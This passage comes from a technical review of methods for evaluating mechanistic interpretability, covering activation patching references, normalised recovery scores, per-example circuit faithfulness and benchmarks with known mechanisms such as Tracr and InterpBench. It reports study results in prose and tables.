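A computed target assumes that the model can do the task. If the model cannot add 3 to 12, even a perfect state swap will not make it answer 15. *MIB* therefore excludes examples where the model errs on the base prompt or any source prompt. The spatial-facts study kept such cases. When the study replaced activations with their own values, which changes nothing, the model answered correctly in 112 of 128 trials.

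For some hypotheses, the source run is the natural standard. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) gives models an altered image, such as a blue strawberry, and has them answer either from the image or from general knowledge. Both runs use the same image and differ only in which kind of information should decide the answer. If a patch from the image-based source run transfers that choice, the patched model should answer "blue", as the source run does. The study therefore defines a recovery of 1 as matching the source run's logit difference.

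### What an edited prompt adds

A run on an edited prompt has two advantages over a computed answer. It supplies a whole probability distribution instead of a single correct word. It also includes the model's own errors, so even when the model is bad at a task, the run shows how it would respond if it had the right information.

Researchers can also choose test cases on which the two references agree. *Context Is King* (2026) studies prompts that impose a new order on familiar items and ask for the item *k* steps after a given one. In one test, the researchers patched the token for the number of steps and checked whether the answer changed to match. They used only pairs that the model answered correctly at both step counts. On those pairs, the algorithm's answer is the same as the intact model's answer when the number in the prompt is edited.

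Another test patched the starting item and compared the result with two computed answers, one based on the order imposed by the prompt and one based on the order the model learned in training. When the model reasoned step by step, the result scored 1.00 against the imposed-order answer and at most 0.14 against the learned-order answer. Checking only whether the patch changed the answer would not have shown which order the model used.

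Matching the run on an edited prompt is sometimes too strict a test. *Beyond the Training Horizon* warns that replacing a whole activation vector can transfer several properties at once, including the content, the stage the computation has reached and other information about the context. The patched run can then differ from the edited-prompt run even if the activation holds the variable in question, because the patch transferred other properties too.

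There may also be no prompt that makes the required change. In the comparison task, the patched model should answer 12 when asked for the larger of 12 and 61. A model that compares correctly will never give that answer to an ordinary prompt, so the only suitable reference is a computed answer.

A suitable source prompt can also be hard to find. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) examines models that have learned conflicting facts about the same person. A source prompt about someone absent from the training data may not trigger reliable recall, and one about a very similar person may activate overlapping memories. Using a different person with the same attribute avoids some of this overlap but introduces other differences between the two people. The study instead runs the same prompt through a second, "clean" model and copies its activations into the model with conflicting memories. This keeps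 the prompt fixed but changes the model, so the patch can work only if both models store the relevant information in a compatible form.

### A reference without a right answer

Open-ended reasoning may have no correct output to compute. *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) studied how a user's suggestion affects a model's judgement of an ethical dilemma. One version of the prompt described a situation and asked whether its author was in the wrong. The other added "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think." The suggestion lowered accuracy, measured against an online community's judgements, from 76.2% to 72.6% in Gemma-4-E4B-it and from 72.3% to 62.5% in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B.

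Two freely generated responses would soon diverge in wording, which would make them hard to compare. The researchers therefore took a response that the model had already written and fed it back under both prompts. At each token, they recorded which next tokens the model considered likely. They then patched activations from one prompt condition into the other and measured

KL recovery = 1 − (mean KL divergence after the patch) / (mean KL divergence without the patch),

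where both divergences are from the opposite prompt condition. The score is 0 if the patch brings the distributions no closer on average and 1 if they become identical.

Im and colleagues patched two groups of tokens identified in an earlier analysis. The first was filler tokens, such as line breaks and indentation, and for DeepSeek also punctuation. The second was the question at the end of the prompt.

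| Model | Best single group | Recovery | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | Filler tokens | 11.4% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Question | 11.3% | 19.3% |

Patching the chosen tokens recovered about 2.3 to 8.1 times as much as patching the same number of random tokens. This supports the claim that these positions carry part of the suggestion's influence. But more than four-fifths of the divergence remained, so the result does not support the stronger claim that the patch puts the model into the state the other prompt produces.

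The same study shows that matching activations is a poor substitute for matching outputs. The researchers trained small modules to edit activations under one prompt. Some modules were trained to reproduce the other condition's activations, and others to reproduce its output distributions. In the DeepSeek model, the modules trained on activations matched the activations better but achieved a KL recovery of only 20.4%, compared with 47.8% for those trained on outputs. In Gemma, training on activations could make recovery negative, meaning that the edited outputs were further from the reference than the unedited outputs were.

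### Changing the damage that a patch has to repair

Choosing a different base run can also change the score, even if the reference run stays the same. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared two kinds of base run. They used the clean run, for example on "The Eiffel Tower is in", as both source and reference. For the base run, they either replaced the landmark with another, such as the Colosseum, or added random noise to the input vectors that represent the original landmark's name.

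The two methods gave different results for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. Zhang and Nanda patched groups of five adjacent layers on 145 pairs of prompts. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, as in earlier work. When the landmark was replaced instead, that peak was barely visible. Across group sizes, the highest effect was two to five times larger with noise than with replacement.

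Noise does not always exaggerate localisation. In some arithmetic tasks with another model, GPT-J, replacing tokens produced the sharper peak. Zhang and Nanda preferred replacement because noise can push a model into states that ordinary text does not produce. They found tentative evidence of this in indirect object identification, a task in which the model completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier work had found an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) that helps by detecting the repeated name. When the base run contained noise, this head appeared to harm performance. It receives the noisy input directly, and its usual pattern of attention had largely disappeared.

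The choice of output measure also changed the findings. GPT-2 small has two known heads that make the correct answer less likely in this task. When names were replaced, only one of them was found using the probability of the correct answer, while both were found using logit difference or KL divergence. One likely reason is that the probability is already low in the base run, so a harmful component can't lower it much further.

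Later work has adopted much of this advice. *MIB* uses logit difference because of Zhang and Nanda's results, and it takes replacement activations from related prompts. It also states that the related prompt largely defines the task, citing Miller and colleagues (2024). If the related prompt swaps in a random name, the circuit only has to score the correct name above an unrelated one. If it reverses the roles of John and Mary, the circuit has to identify which of the two received the book, so a circuit that passes the first test could fail this one.

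Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report results that show how much the replacement values matter. They compare circuits found with a fast approximation to activation patching, using either average activations or activations from a related prompt. The score is *MIB*'s distance between circuit and model, so lower is better. On indirect object identification, the results were:

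| Model | Circuit found with averages | Circuit found with related prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The search that used related prompts also did better than the search that used averages in the other seven combinations of model and task. However, every final test replaced activations outside the circuit with those from related prompts, so the first search had the advantage of matching the test, as *MIB* acknowledges. Its higher scores therefore do not establish that it finds the true mechanism more reliably. On a model with a known circuit, the search that used averages did slightly better.

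The ranking also depends on whether the researcher wants a circuit that resembles the model or one that performs well. Arad and colleagues report a second score that rewards performance, where higher is better. The circuits found with averages scored higher on indirect object identification in Qwen-2.5 (0.71 against 0.26) and Llama-3.1 (0.98 against 0.85), but lower in the other nine combinations of task and model.

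### Averaging before or after dividing

Even with the same runs and the same output measure, researchers can calculate recovery over a dataset in two ways. The comparison-task study computes recovery for each example and averages the results, while Im and colleagues average the outputs first and then divide.

For the three marketing questions discussed earlier, averaging the individual recoveries gives a very different result from calculating recovery from the average outputs. The individual recoveries were 2.15, 1.32 and −1.57, which average 0.63. The average output was 0.36 for the reference, 0.25 for the base and 0.02 for the circuit. Dividing the difference between circuit and base by the difference between reference and base gives about −2.1. Depending on the calculation, the same results can suggest that the circuits recover most of the behaviour or that they do far worse than the corrupted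 runs.

Averaging individual recoveries gives a lot of influence to questions where the base and reference barely differ, while dividing the averages gives more influence to questions with large changes in output, such as the third, where the circuit lost the answer. A few such examples can then determine the score for the whole dataset. Neither number shows how well the circuit works on a typical question, and a paper that reports only "mean recovery" leaves it unclear which method was used.

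### How the zero point can flatter a score

Normalised recovery also depends on the run that counts as zero. Rearranging the formula makes this easier to see:

1 − recovery = (reference − patched) / (reference − zero point).

The numerator is the error that remains after the patch. If the researcher chooses a worse zero point, the denominator grows and the same error looks smaller.

"Loss recovered", a score for sparse autoencoders, illustrates the problem. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents a model's activations as combinations of a small number of features from a large learned set. To test it, a researcher replaces the activations in one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measures how much worse the model becomes at predicting text. Loss recovered compares this damage with the damage from replacing the layer's activations with zeros:

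loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − loss of the intact model).

Suppose the intact model has a loss of 3.0 nats per token, and the reconstruction raises it to 3.3. If filling the layer with zeros raises the loss to 13, loss recovered is 97%. If the researcher fills the layer with average activations instead, and this gives a loss of 5, the score falls to 85%. The reconstruction is equally good in both cases. The 0.3 nat increase means that the geometric mean of the probability the model gives to the correct next token falls by about a quarter. A score of 97% makes that damage easy to overlook, because deleting a layer's output can raise the loss so much that almost any reasonable reconstruction scores well by comparison. Reporting the increase in loss alongside the percentage would avoid this.

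Good reconstruction also doesn't show that the features are useful for explaining a particular computation. *MIB* tests this by patching selected features and checking whether the model gives the algorithm's answer. On the easy science questions with Llama-3.1, autoencoder features reached 67% for the position of the correct option at the best layer, while selecting from the model's ordinary activation dimensions reached 82%. For the answer letter, the figures were 94% and 100%.

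Circuit scores also depend on the zero point. In *MIB*, a faithfulness of 0 corresponds to the empty circuit, which is the model with every component replaced. If the replacements come from a related prompt with the opposite answer, the empty circuit gives that answer the higher logit. If the logit difference is +3 for the intact model and −3 for the empty circuit, a circuit that gives both answers the same logit has a faithfulness of 0.5. If replacing components with average activations instead gave the empty circuit a logit difference of 0, the same circuit would score 0.

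In practice, random circuits do not seem to gain much from this. In *MIB*, their average distance from perfect faithfulness was between 0.68 and 0.75 across the eleven combinations of model and task, far worse than for most circuits found by deliberate search. Including random circuits as a baseline lets readers judge a score without relying on the zero point alone.

The same applies to the low recoveries in the study of ethical dilemmas. Its zero point is the intact model's run on the other prompt, which already produces fluent text and usually reaches the same judgement as the reference run. A patch therefore has to reproduce the specific effect of one sentence. If the zero point had been a model with a deleted layer, the same patched runs would probably have scored much higher without being any closer to the reference.

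## Experiments that score each example separately

An average can hide failures on individual inputs, so some researchers score each input separately and look at how the scores are spread and which inputs fail.

### The worst inputs for three published circuits

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) was an early attempt to score each example separately. It used three circuits that other researchers had published. The first explains how GPT-2 small does indirect object identification. The second, the greater-than circuit, explains how the same model completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" with a later year. The third, the docstring circuit, explains how a small four-layer model names the next parameter in a Python function's documentation.

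Each test runs the circuit on one input, while everything outside the circuit takes its activations from a second input. The researchers drew 1,000 inputs of each kind, paired every input of one kind with every input of the other, and computed the KL divergence from the intact model to the circuit for each of the million pairs.

| Circuit | Mean | Median | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | Largest |
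|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 2.07 | 3.77 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 3.66 | 6.66 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Indirect object identification | 5.15 | 5.12 | 7.99 | 9.25 | 14.64 |

The circuit for indirect object identification differs a lot from the model even on a typical pair, although the paper stresses the gap between the average and the worst cases. If these values are in nats and the intact model were certain of its answer, a divergence of 5.12 would mean that the circuit gives that answer a probability of 0.6%.

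How the study paired its inputs probably explains some of this. In the original dataset for indirect object identification, paired inputs differed only in their names. In this study they could also differ in the place and the object, so the replacement activations changed more than the circuit was meant to explain. That makes the test stricter, because a circuit passes only if nothing outside it uses the place or the object either.

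The individual failures are more informative than the percentiles. On indirect object identification, the worst pairs often involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that some components outside the circuit are inactive in ordinary sentences but respond to romantic objects. In seven of the ten worst docstring pairs, the replacement activations came from the same function, which had a parameter called "file". The circuit then tended to predict "file", even though the word did not appear in the input it was running on. These docstring failures depended mainly on the input that supplied the replacements, so each score in such a test applies to a pair of inputs rather than a single example.

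The greater-than circuit failed more mildly. Even on its ten worst pairs, its top answer matched the model's. In these pairs, the circuit ran on a late year such as 94, which leaves only five valid completions, while the replacements came from an early year such as 01, which allows almost any completion. The divergence is probably large because the circuit spreads its probability over too many years.

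### How many inputs it takes to bound a percentile

A sample can put an upper bound on a percentile of the divergence but not on the worst case, because a rare input outside the sample may be worse. If a researcher draws 59 independent inputs, the probability that all 59 divergences fall below the true 95th percentile is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. She can therefore be 95% confident that the largest of them is at least as high as the 95th percentile. The same confidence for the 99th percentile requires 299 inputs.

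The largest value is often much higher than the percentile, so this bound is loose. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version that allows tighter ones. Sort the *n* divergences and take the value at rank *k* = (p + ε)n, rounded up, where p is the percentile written as a fraction and ε is a small safety margin. Then

P(the bound holds) = P( Binomial(n, p) ≤ k − 1 ).

The bound fails only if at least *k* of the sampled values lie below the true percentile, and each does so with probability p. Tighter bounds and higher percentiles need more inputs:

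| Percentile to bound | Percentile of the sample used as the bound | Confidence | Inputs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 99th | 95% | 59 |
| 95th | 96th | 95% | 1,282 |
| 99th | 99.5th | 95% | 1,049 |
| 99.9th | 99.95th | 99.9% | 31,236 |

The formula assumes independent samples. The million pairs in the study reuse the same 1,000 inputs of each kind, so the researchers cautiously count them as 1,000 samples. With 1,000 samples, the sample's 96th percentile is an upper bound on the true 95th percentile with 92% confidence. The bound also applies only to inputs that the sampling procedure can produce. The dataset for indirect object identification had eight possible objects, so the percentiles don't measure how the circuit handles any other object.

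### Agreement on correct answers and on errors

A high KL divergence doesn't show whether the circuit gives a different answer from the model. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* compares their answers and reports agreement separately for inputs that the intact model gets right and inputs it gets wrong. The circuit is scored against the model's own answer, so when the model is wrong, the circuit agrees only if it gives the same wrong answer. For example, GPT-2 small completes "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to" with "Courtney" instead of "Sara".

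The study tested the published manual circuit for indirect object identification and circuits from three automated methods. ACDC removes connections one at a time, EAP-IG uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters, and Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep. With mean replacement, the results were:

| Circuit | Normalised faithfulness | Correct answers matched | Errors matched |
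|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The manual circuit scores nearly perfectly on normalised faithfulness, yet it fails to reproduce most of the model's errors. Overall agreement would not reveal this either, because GPT-2 small makes errors on only 884 of the 100,000 test prompts. The manual circuit agrees with the model on about 98.8% of all prompts. A rule that always gives the correct name would agree on 99.1%, more than any of the four circuits, even though it contains none of the model's mechanism.

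The study restricts the model and the circuit to the two names in the prompt, so random guessing would match half of the model's errors. All four circuits match fewer than half because they usually give the correct name where the model gives the wrong one.

The three automated searches rewarded closeness to the model's whole output distribution, so a reward for correct answers does not explain this result. Errors made up only 135 of the 13,000 prompts used for the search, so they had little influence on it. But their rarity cannot be the only reason. On a set of difficult science questions, Gemma-2 2B was wrong on 38% of the examples used for the search, and a circuit with 1% of the model's connections still matched 80.3% of the model's correct answers and only 54.4% of its errors.

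When the researchers gave the model's errors half of the total weight in an ACDC search on indirect object identification, agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. At the model's natural error rate, this change gains two or three matches per 1,000 prompts and loses about 76.

A small gap between the two kinds of agreement can result from poor agreement on correct answers. For the manual docstring circuit, switching from mean to resample replacement reduced the gap from 41 percentage points to 8, mostly because agreement on correct answers fell from 77% to 47%. But with mean replacement, a docstring circuit found by EAP-IG matched errors slightly more often than correct answers (69.4% versus 65.6%).

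### Comparing equally close decisions

Models tend to make errors when two answers have similar scores, and a small deviation in the circuit can then reverse the choice. The gap between errors and correct answers might therefore reflect how close the decisions were. To check this, the researchers paired each error with a correct answer for which the difference between the model's top two scores was the same to within 0.1 logits.

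| Task and circuit | Gap on all inputs | Gap on matched inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification, manual, mean replacement | 84.3 | 80.1 |
| Indirect object identification, EAP-IG, mean replacement | 57.4 | 39.5 |
| Indirect object identification, EAP-IG, resample replacement | 46.4 | 21.6 |
| Difficult science questions, Llama-3.1 8B, 2% of connections | 25.1 | −8.2 |

The gaps are in percentage points. For the Llama circuit, close decisions account for the whole gap. The circuit matched 80.0% of all correct answers but only 46.7% of the close ones, which is lower than the 54.9% of errors it matched.

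The manual circuit, by contrast, still matched 94.9% of the close correct answers but 14.8% of the errors paired with them. Random deviations would have changed close answers in both directions, but this circuit mostly changed wrong answers to right ones. It seems to lack something that pushes the intact model towards the wrong name.

### Restoring the missing heads

The researchers looked for that missing part among the attention heads. The manual circuit keeps 26 heads, each at one position in the sentence. The researchers searched 3,574 other combinations of head and position for additions that would reproduce errors without losing many correct answers, and chose 63. They then tested the extended circuit on 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong.

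| Circuit | Errors matched | Correct answers matched |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 14.2% | 99.34% |
| Manual with 63 additions | 75.1% | 98.93% |

The extension gained matches on 137 errors and lost them on 106 correct answers. Any addition brings a circuit closer to the full model, so the study also tested random extensions with the same structure. These matched between 17% and 41% of errors, with a median of 29%, which is about double the manual circuit's score but far below the extension's 75%. A constant push towards the wrong name, set to lose the same number of correct answers, matched 20%. The extension's score therefore depends on which heads it adds. On a further sample of 5,200 prompts, agreement on correct answers fell by 0.85 points, more than the 0.5 points the search allowed.

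The search selected heads for reproducing errors, so the high score is weak evidence about how those heads cause them. The researchers tested the 137 newly matched errors with further patches. Some of the added heads read the object in the sentence. When the researchers replaced what these heads read with activations from a prompt about a snack, such as "gave a snack to" instead of "gave a bone to", the circuit gave the correct name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they repeated the swap while holding fixed the heads that normally stop the model from repeating the giver's name, 68 of the 107 corrections disappeared. The object word therefore affects the answer partly by changing what those heads do. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso had suspected that objects matter through components outside the circuit, although they were looking at different failures.

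Agreement with a reference run does not prove a mechanism, even when it is measured separately on correct answers and errors. In a circuit for the difficult science questions in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, researchers added a fitted constant to the score of each answer option. On questions they had held out from the fitting, this raised agreement from 38.5% to 62.8% on errors and from 59.3% to 70.3% on correct answers, even though the circuit's components stayed the same. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* therefore treats reproducing errors as necessary but not sufficient for explaining a model's behaviour. Whether it is necessary depends on what the circuit is meant to explain. If a circuit is proposed only as an account of how the model gets the right answer, missing errors makes it incomplete but does not refute it.

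### Sorting inputs into groups that allow swaps

IIA can hide failures in the same way, since it combines swaps that always work with swaps that never do. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) separate these cases by testing inputs in pairs. They call two inputs interchange-consistent if, for every variable in the hypothesised algorithm, patching from either input into the other gives the answer the algorithm predicts. They then look for large groups of inputs in which every pair is consistent. Finding the largest such group is computationally intractable, so they build groups step by step and accept one if 98% of its pairs are consistent. They leave out inputs that the model answers wrongly.

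Their simplest example is a version of GPT-2 small trained to compute "(p and q) or r", where p, q and r each represent whether two symbols in the input match or differ. They deliberately began with an incomplete hypothesis, that a certain location holds the final answer. Its IIA was about 0.78, which is hard to interpret alone. The inputs separated into two groups according to whether "p and q" was true. Swaps usually worked within each group and often failed between them, which suggests that the location held only r.

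A short calculation shows why this would produce such a score. Suppose the location holds r exactly, and p, q and r are independent and each true half of the time. After a patch, the model computes

(p and q in the base) or (r in the source),

while the hypothesis predicts the source's answer,

(p and q in the source) or (r in the source).

These differ only when r is false in the source and "p and q" differs between the two inputs. That happens with probability 1/2 × 3/8, or about 0.19, so IIA would be 0.81, close to what the study measured. All of these failures would occur between the groups.

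Success within a group can still be very weak evidence. When "p and q" is true, the answer is always "true", so a patch that did nothing would pass every test. A successful swap is evidence that the location holds r when "p and q" is false, because the answer then equals r and many swaps should change it.

Li and colleagues then added "p and q" to the hypothesis as a separate variable and repeated the procedure. They concluded that the model first combines p with q and then combines the result with r. An algorithm that computes "(p or r) and (q or r)" would give the same answers on every input, so only interventions could distinguish the two algorithms.

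In their second task, Gemma-2 2B reads ten statements like "John fills a cup with beer" and answers a question such as "Who filled a cup?" The hypothesis is that the model stores the position of the relevant statement and uses it to look up the name. Only 24% of input pairs were consistent. The group where the intervention worked consisted mostly of questions about the first three statements and the last one, and excluded most questions about the six in the middle. Swapping between the first and last statements should change the answer, so these successes support the hypothesis for the ends of the list.

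The third task shows the opposite. The researchers used a method that tries to isolate the part of Llama-3.1 8B's activations that represents the language spoken in a city. Its IIA on new examples was 14.3%. Sorting the inputs revealed one group of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. But a swap between two English-speaking cities is supposed to leave the language as English, so the high scores show that these swaps did little damage. The failed swaps between languages are better evidence about whether the patch carries the language. Li and colleagues likewise conclude that the method separated a few clusters of cities and did not capture language in general.

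The search also chooses inputs because their swaps work, so high agreement within a group is guaranteed on the inputs used to find it. To check that the groups weren't due to chance, the researchers trained classifiers to predict which new inputs would belong to them. In the task with ten statements, a classifier that used only the statement's position selected new inputs with an IIA of 90%. One that used features from a sparse autoencoder reached 98%, but the position rule is easier to state and to challenge.

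### One set of patches, two rankings

An experiment with Show-o2, a model that processes and generates both text and images, shows how much a ranking can depend on the score. In *The Elephant in the Question*, Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026) trained three versions of the model, each with a different random seed, to represent the state of objects in short stories. For example, a slice of bread that has been in a toaster should be brown. The training rewarded the model's hidden states when its own image generator could turn them into the right picture, and gave no direct feedback on text answers.

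They then ran the untrained model on 56 stories, each followed by a question with two possible answers. At every layer, they replaced the hidden state of the word for the object with the state that a trained version had computed on the same text. The trained version's run is both the source of the replacement states and the reference. The untrained model answered 41 of the 56 questions correctly, with an average margin of 1.02 in favour of the right answer.

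| Trained version | Its own correct answers | Its own margin | Correct answers after the patch | Margin after the patch | Share of margin gain carried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 1.97 | 47 | 1.38 | 38% |
| 2 | 46 | 2.07 | 47 | 1.43 | 39% |
| 3 | 51 | 3.50 | 49 | 1.53 | 21% |

The patch from version 3 produced the most correct answers and the highest margin, but the smallest share of the margin gain. Its share is small because version 3's own margin is so large. The patch added 0.51 to the untrained model's margin, out of a possible 2.48, while the patch from version 1 added 0.36 out of a possible 0.95.

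Normalising the answers in the same way also reverses their ranking. The patches carried 100%, 120% and 80% of the gain in correct answers, so version 3 comes last again. The disagreement is therefore between absolute and normalised scores. Version 3's states help the untrained model most, but they account for the smallest share of their version's improvement.

The totals don't show whether the patched run and its reference agree on individual stories. With version 1, each run answered 47 stories correctly, but these may not be the same 47. With version 2, the patched run answered one more story correctly than its reference, so the two must disagree on at least one. Counting the stories that both runs got right, that only one got right, and that both got wrong would show how often they agree.

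To check the procedure, Braun and colleagues swapped in the model's own states and recovered every margin exactly, so swapping itself did not change the answers. They claim only that the patched states carry part of the correction, and note that the swap doesn't isolate the information visible in the pictures.

### What agreement on one input can miss

Per-example scores have their own weakness, which Wu and colleagues describe in their study of variance. A circuit's output can match the model's on one input and be far from it on all others. This can explain why adding connections sometimes makes the score on a sentence worse, as in the grammar example, where the error rose from 0.267 to around 80. The small circuit may have matched the model on that sentence by coincidence, and the larger one could be closer to the model on most other sentences.

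Wu and colleagues show that a circuit can closely match the intact model on one sentence but not on another from the same task. They found one circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" and another for "The teachers the parent", and measured the probability of verbs in the correct form minus that of verbs in the wrong form. On the first sentence, its own circuit gave 0.34, close to the intact model's 0.35. On the second sentence, the same circuit gave −0.22, which means it preferred the wrong verb form, while the intact model gave 0.12.

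They also propose a more cautious score for single inputs, which is the worst error among a circuit and all the larger ones tested. This prevents a small circuit from scoring well because of a chance match, but it also worsens the small circuit's score when only larger circuits fail.

Averaging over many inputs is more informative. Of the two ways to average recovery, Wu and colleagues recommend adding up the effects over all inputs before dividing, so that inputs with weak effects have little influence. This still allows cancellation, which dividing the sum of the absolute gaps by the sum of the absolute effects would prevent:

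relative error = Σ |circuit's effect − model's effect| / Σ |model's effect|.

Wu and colleagues consider most of the variation between inputs benign, because the undivided gap tends to be small where the score is extreme. That is reasonable for a claim about the size of an effect, but not always for a claim about answers, because even a small gap can change the answer if the model's decision was close. The errors in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* show how often a circuit can differ from the model without much effect on the circuit's average score.

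The inputs also have to vary in ways that change the circuit. Wu and colleagues found circuits in GPT-2 small for individual sentences from a grammar task and compared them across sentence templates. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups had almost no connections in common. A thousand sentences from a single template can give a good bound on the 95th percentile for that template, but they don't test the circuits in the other group.

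## Experiments on models whose mechanism is known

Scoring each input separately reveals failures that an average hides, but a patch or circuit that agrees with the reference run on every input tested could still be wrong. To measure how often the test gives the wrong result, researchers need cases where they already know the right answer. They can then count how many wrong candidates pass and how many right ones fail.

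### Fixing the truth in advance

Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. It gives each variable in the program its own place in the network's activations. If the program counts opening and closing brackets and checks whether the counts are equal, a researcher knows which numbers hold the count of opening brackets and what the network should output if she replaces them. A test that works on a compiled model may still fail on a trained one, because a trained model usually spreads a variable over many dimensions and uses the same dimensions for several variables.

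The models in InterpBench, which Gupta and colleagues released in 2024, are closer to ordinary models than Tracr's are, because their weights come from training. Gupta and colleagues assigned each variable of a program to particular components of a network. During training, they swapped activations between inputs and rewarded the network for giving the answer that the program gives under the same swap. They also penalised it if components outside the circuit affected the output. However, the tasks are small, and ordinary language models are not trained to keep a variable in a chosen component. The ground truth is also less certain than with Tracr, because it rests on the same kind of swap that IIA measures.

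A third approach is to train a model in the usual way on a task whose states the researcher can compute, such as counting. She then knows exactly what should follow if the count changes from 2 to 3, which gives her an exact reference for a patch. However, the mechanism the network uses to keep count remains a hypothesis. These models are also trained on only one narrow kind of data.

### Choosing between two circuits of the same size

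If faithfulness is a good guide to the true mechanism, the more faithful of two circuits should at least be the one closer to that mechanism. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this on ten InterpBench models and on four tasks whose circuits researchers had worked out by hand. Three of these tasks came up earlier (indirect object identification, greater-than and docstring). In the fourth, GPT-2 small completes acronyms.

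Geng and colleagues made candidate circuits by replacing some connections in the known or published circuit with the same number from outside it. They replaced as few as one connection and as many as 75% of them, so the candidates differed in quality but not in size. For the acronym task, they swapped whole attention heads.

Each candidate received two scores. *Validation faithfulness* is the KL divergence from the intact model to the circuit, averaged over 100 prompts, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. *Held-out agreement* is the share of answers on 100 other prompts for which the circuit and the intact model give the same answer. The greater-than task is an exception, because there the second score only checks whether the circuit names a later year. Faithfulness misranks a pair of circuits B and W if

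agreement(B) > agreement(W), but faithfulness(W) > faithfulness(B).

The researchers computed faithfulness with resample, mean and zero replacement in turn, but always used resample replacement for held-out agreement. These are the shares of pairs of edited circuits that faithfulness misranked:

| Task | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
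| Greater-than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Docstring | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |
| InterpBench (range over ten tasks) | 0.7–16.3% | 1.1–21.6% | 8.4–70.2% |

Zero replacement did no better than chance on the greater-than task, since tossing a coin would misrank at most half of the pairs. When Geng and colleagues exchanged half of the published greater-than circuit's connections, the share of valid years fell from 99.7% to 55.7% on average. Zero replacement still misranked the damaged circuit and the original in 26 of 30 comparisons.

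The published circuits are only reconstructions, so the InterpBench results are better evidence about known mechanisms. In one InterpBench model, zero replacement misranked 71.7% of the pairs containing the known circuit and an edited one. The circuit with higher faithfulness had held-out agreement 61 percentage points lower on average. The known circuit matched 99.9% of the model's answers, so an edited circuit's agreement could be at most about 0.1 points higher. Gaps this large can therefore arise only if the edited circuit had higher faithfulness than the known one.

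### How much the errors cost

With resample replacement, the mistakes are much smaller. Across the four tasks with published circuits there were 50,535 pairs of edited circuits:

| Replacement | Misranked pairs | Median loss of agreement | Pairs with a loss of at least 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resample | 2,879 (5.7%) | 1.0 points | 333 (0.7%) |
| Mean | 7,824 (15.5%) | 3.0 points | 2,968 (5.9%) |
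| Zero | 16,234 (32.1%) | 14.1 points | 10,607 (21.0%) |

Each held-out prompt was run with replacement activations from three other prompts, giving 300 answers per circuit on a task like indirect object identification. A loss of one point is therefore only three answers. Many of the misrankings with resample replacement could be due to the choice of prompts.

Others would remain even with unlimited data, because KL divergence and top-answer agreement can rank circuits differently, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge. With mean or zero replacement, the two scores also use different replacement values. A high rate in those columns shows that the two tests disagree, but determining which is wrong requires a known circuit.

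Geng and colleagues then looked at circuits that automated searches had found. They ran four methods 30 times per task. ACDC and EAP-IG are familiar from earlier, EAP is a simpler version of EAP-IG that uses the gradient at a single point, and Edge-SP learns which connections to keep. Each comparison was between two circuits of the same size from the same method. On the four tasks with published circuits, the misranking rates were:

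| Method | Resample | Mean | Zero | Average loss with resample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 2.0 points |

The resample rates, 13.2% to 24.4%, are higher than for the edited circuits, probably because circuits from one method tend to be about equally good, which makes them hard to rank. For the same reason, the loss from picking the wrong one is small. The resample rates in the InterpBench models were between 2.5% and 16.2%, and the average loss was below 0.4 points for every method.

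The main limit of the study is that held-out agreement is itself a form of behavioural agreement, and Geng and colleagues claim only a failure to rank circuits by behaviour. In the InterpBench results, the known circuits matched between 97.3% and 100% of the models' answers. The circuits from EAP-IG, an automated search, did better on average in nine of the ten models and equally well in the tenth. Held-out agreement therefore does not identify the true mechanism, since it usually ranks the circuit found by the search above the known one.

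The researchers also had to decide how to convert the InterpBench circuits, because InterpBench specifies which components belong to a circuit and this study tested individual connections. Keeping only the connections that InterpBench lists would have dropped part of what those components do, so the researchers kept every outgoing connection of each component. In one model, this increased the number of connections from 30 to 587. They checked that the converted circuits gave the same answers as the originals, and left out one model for which they could not resolve the conversion.

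### Restoring the inputs that a circuit lost

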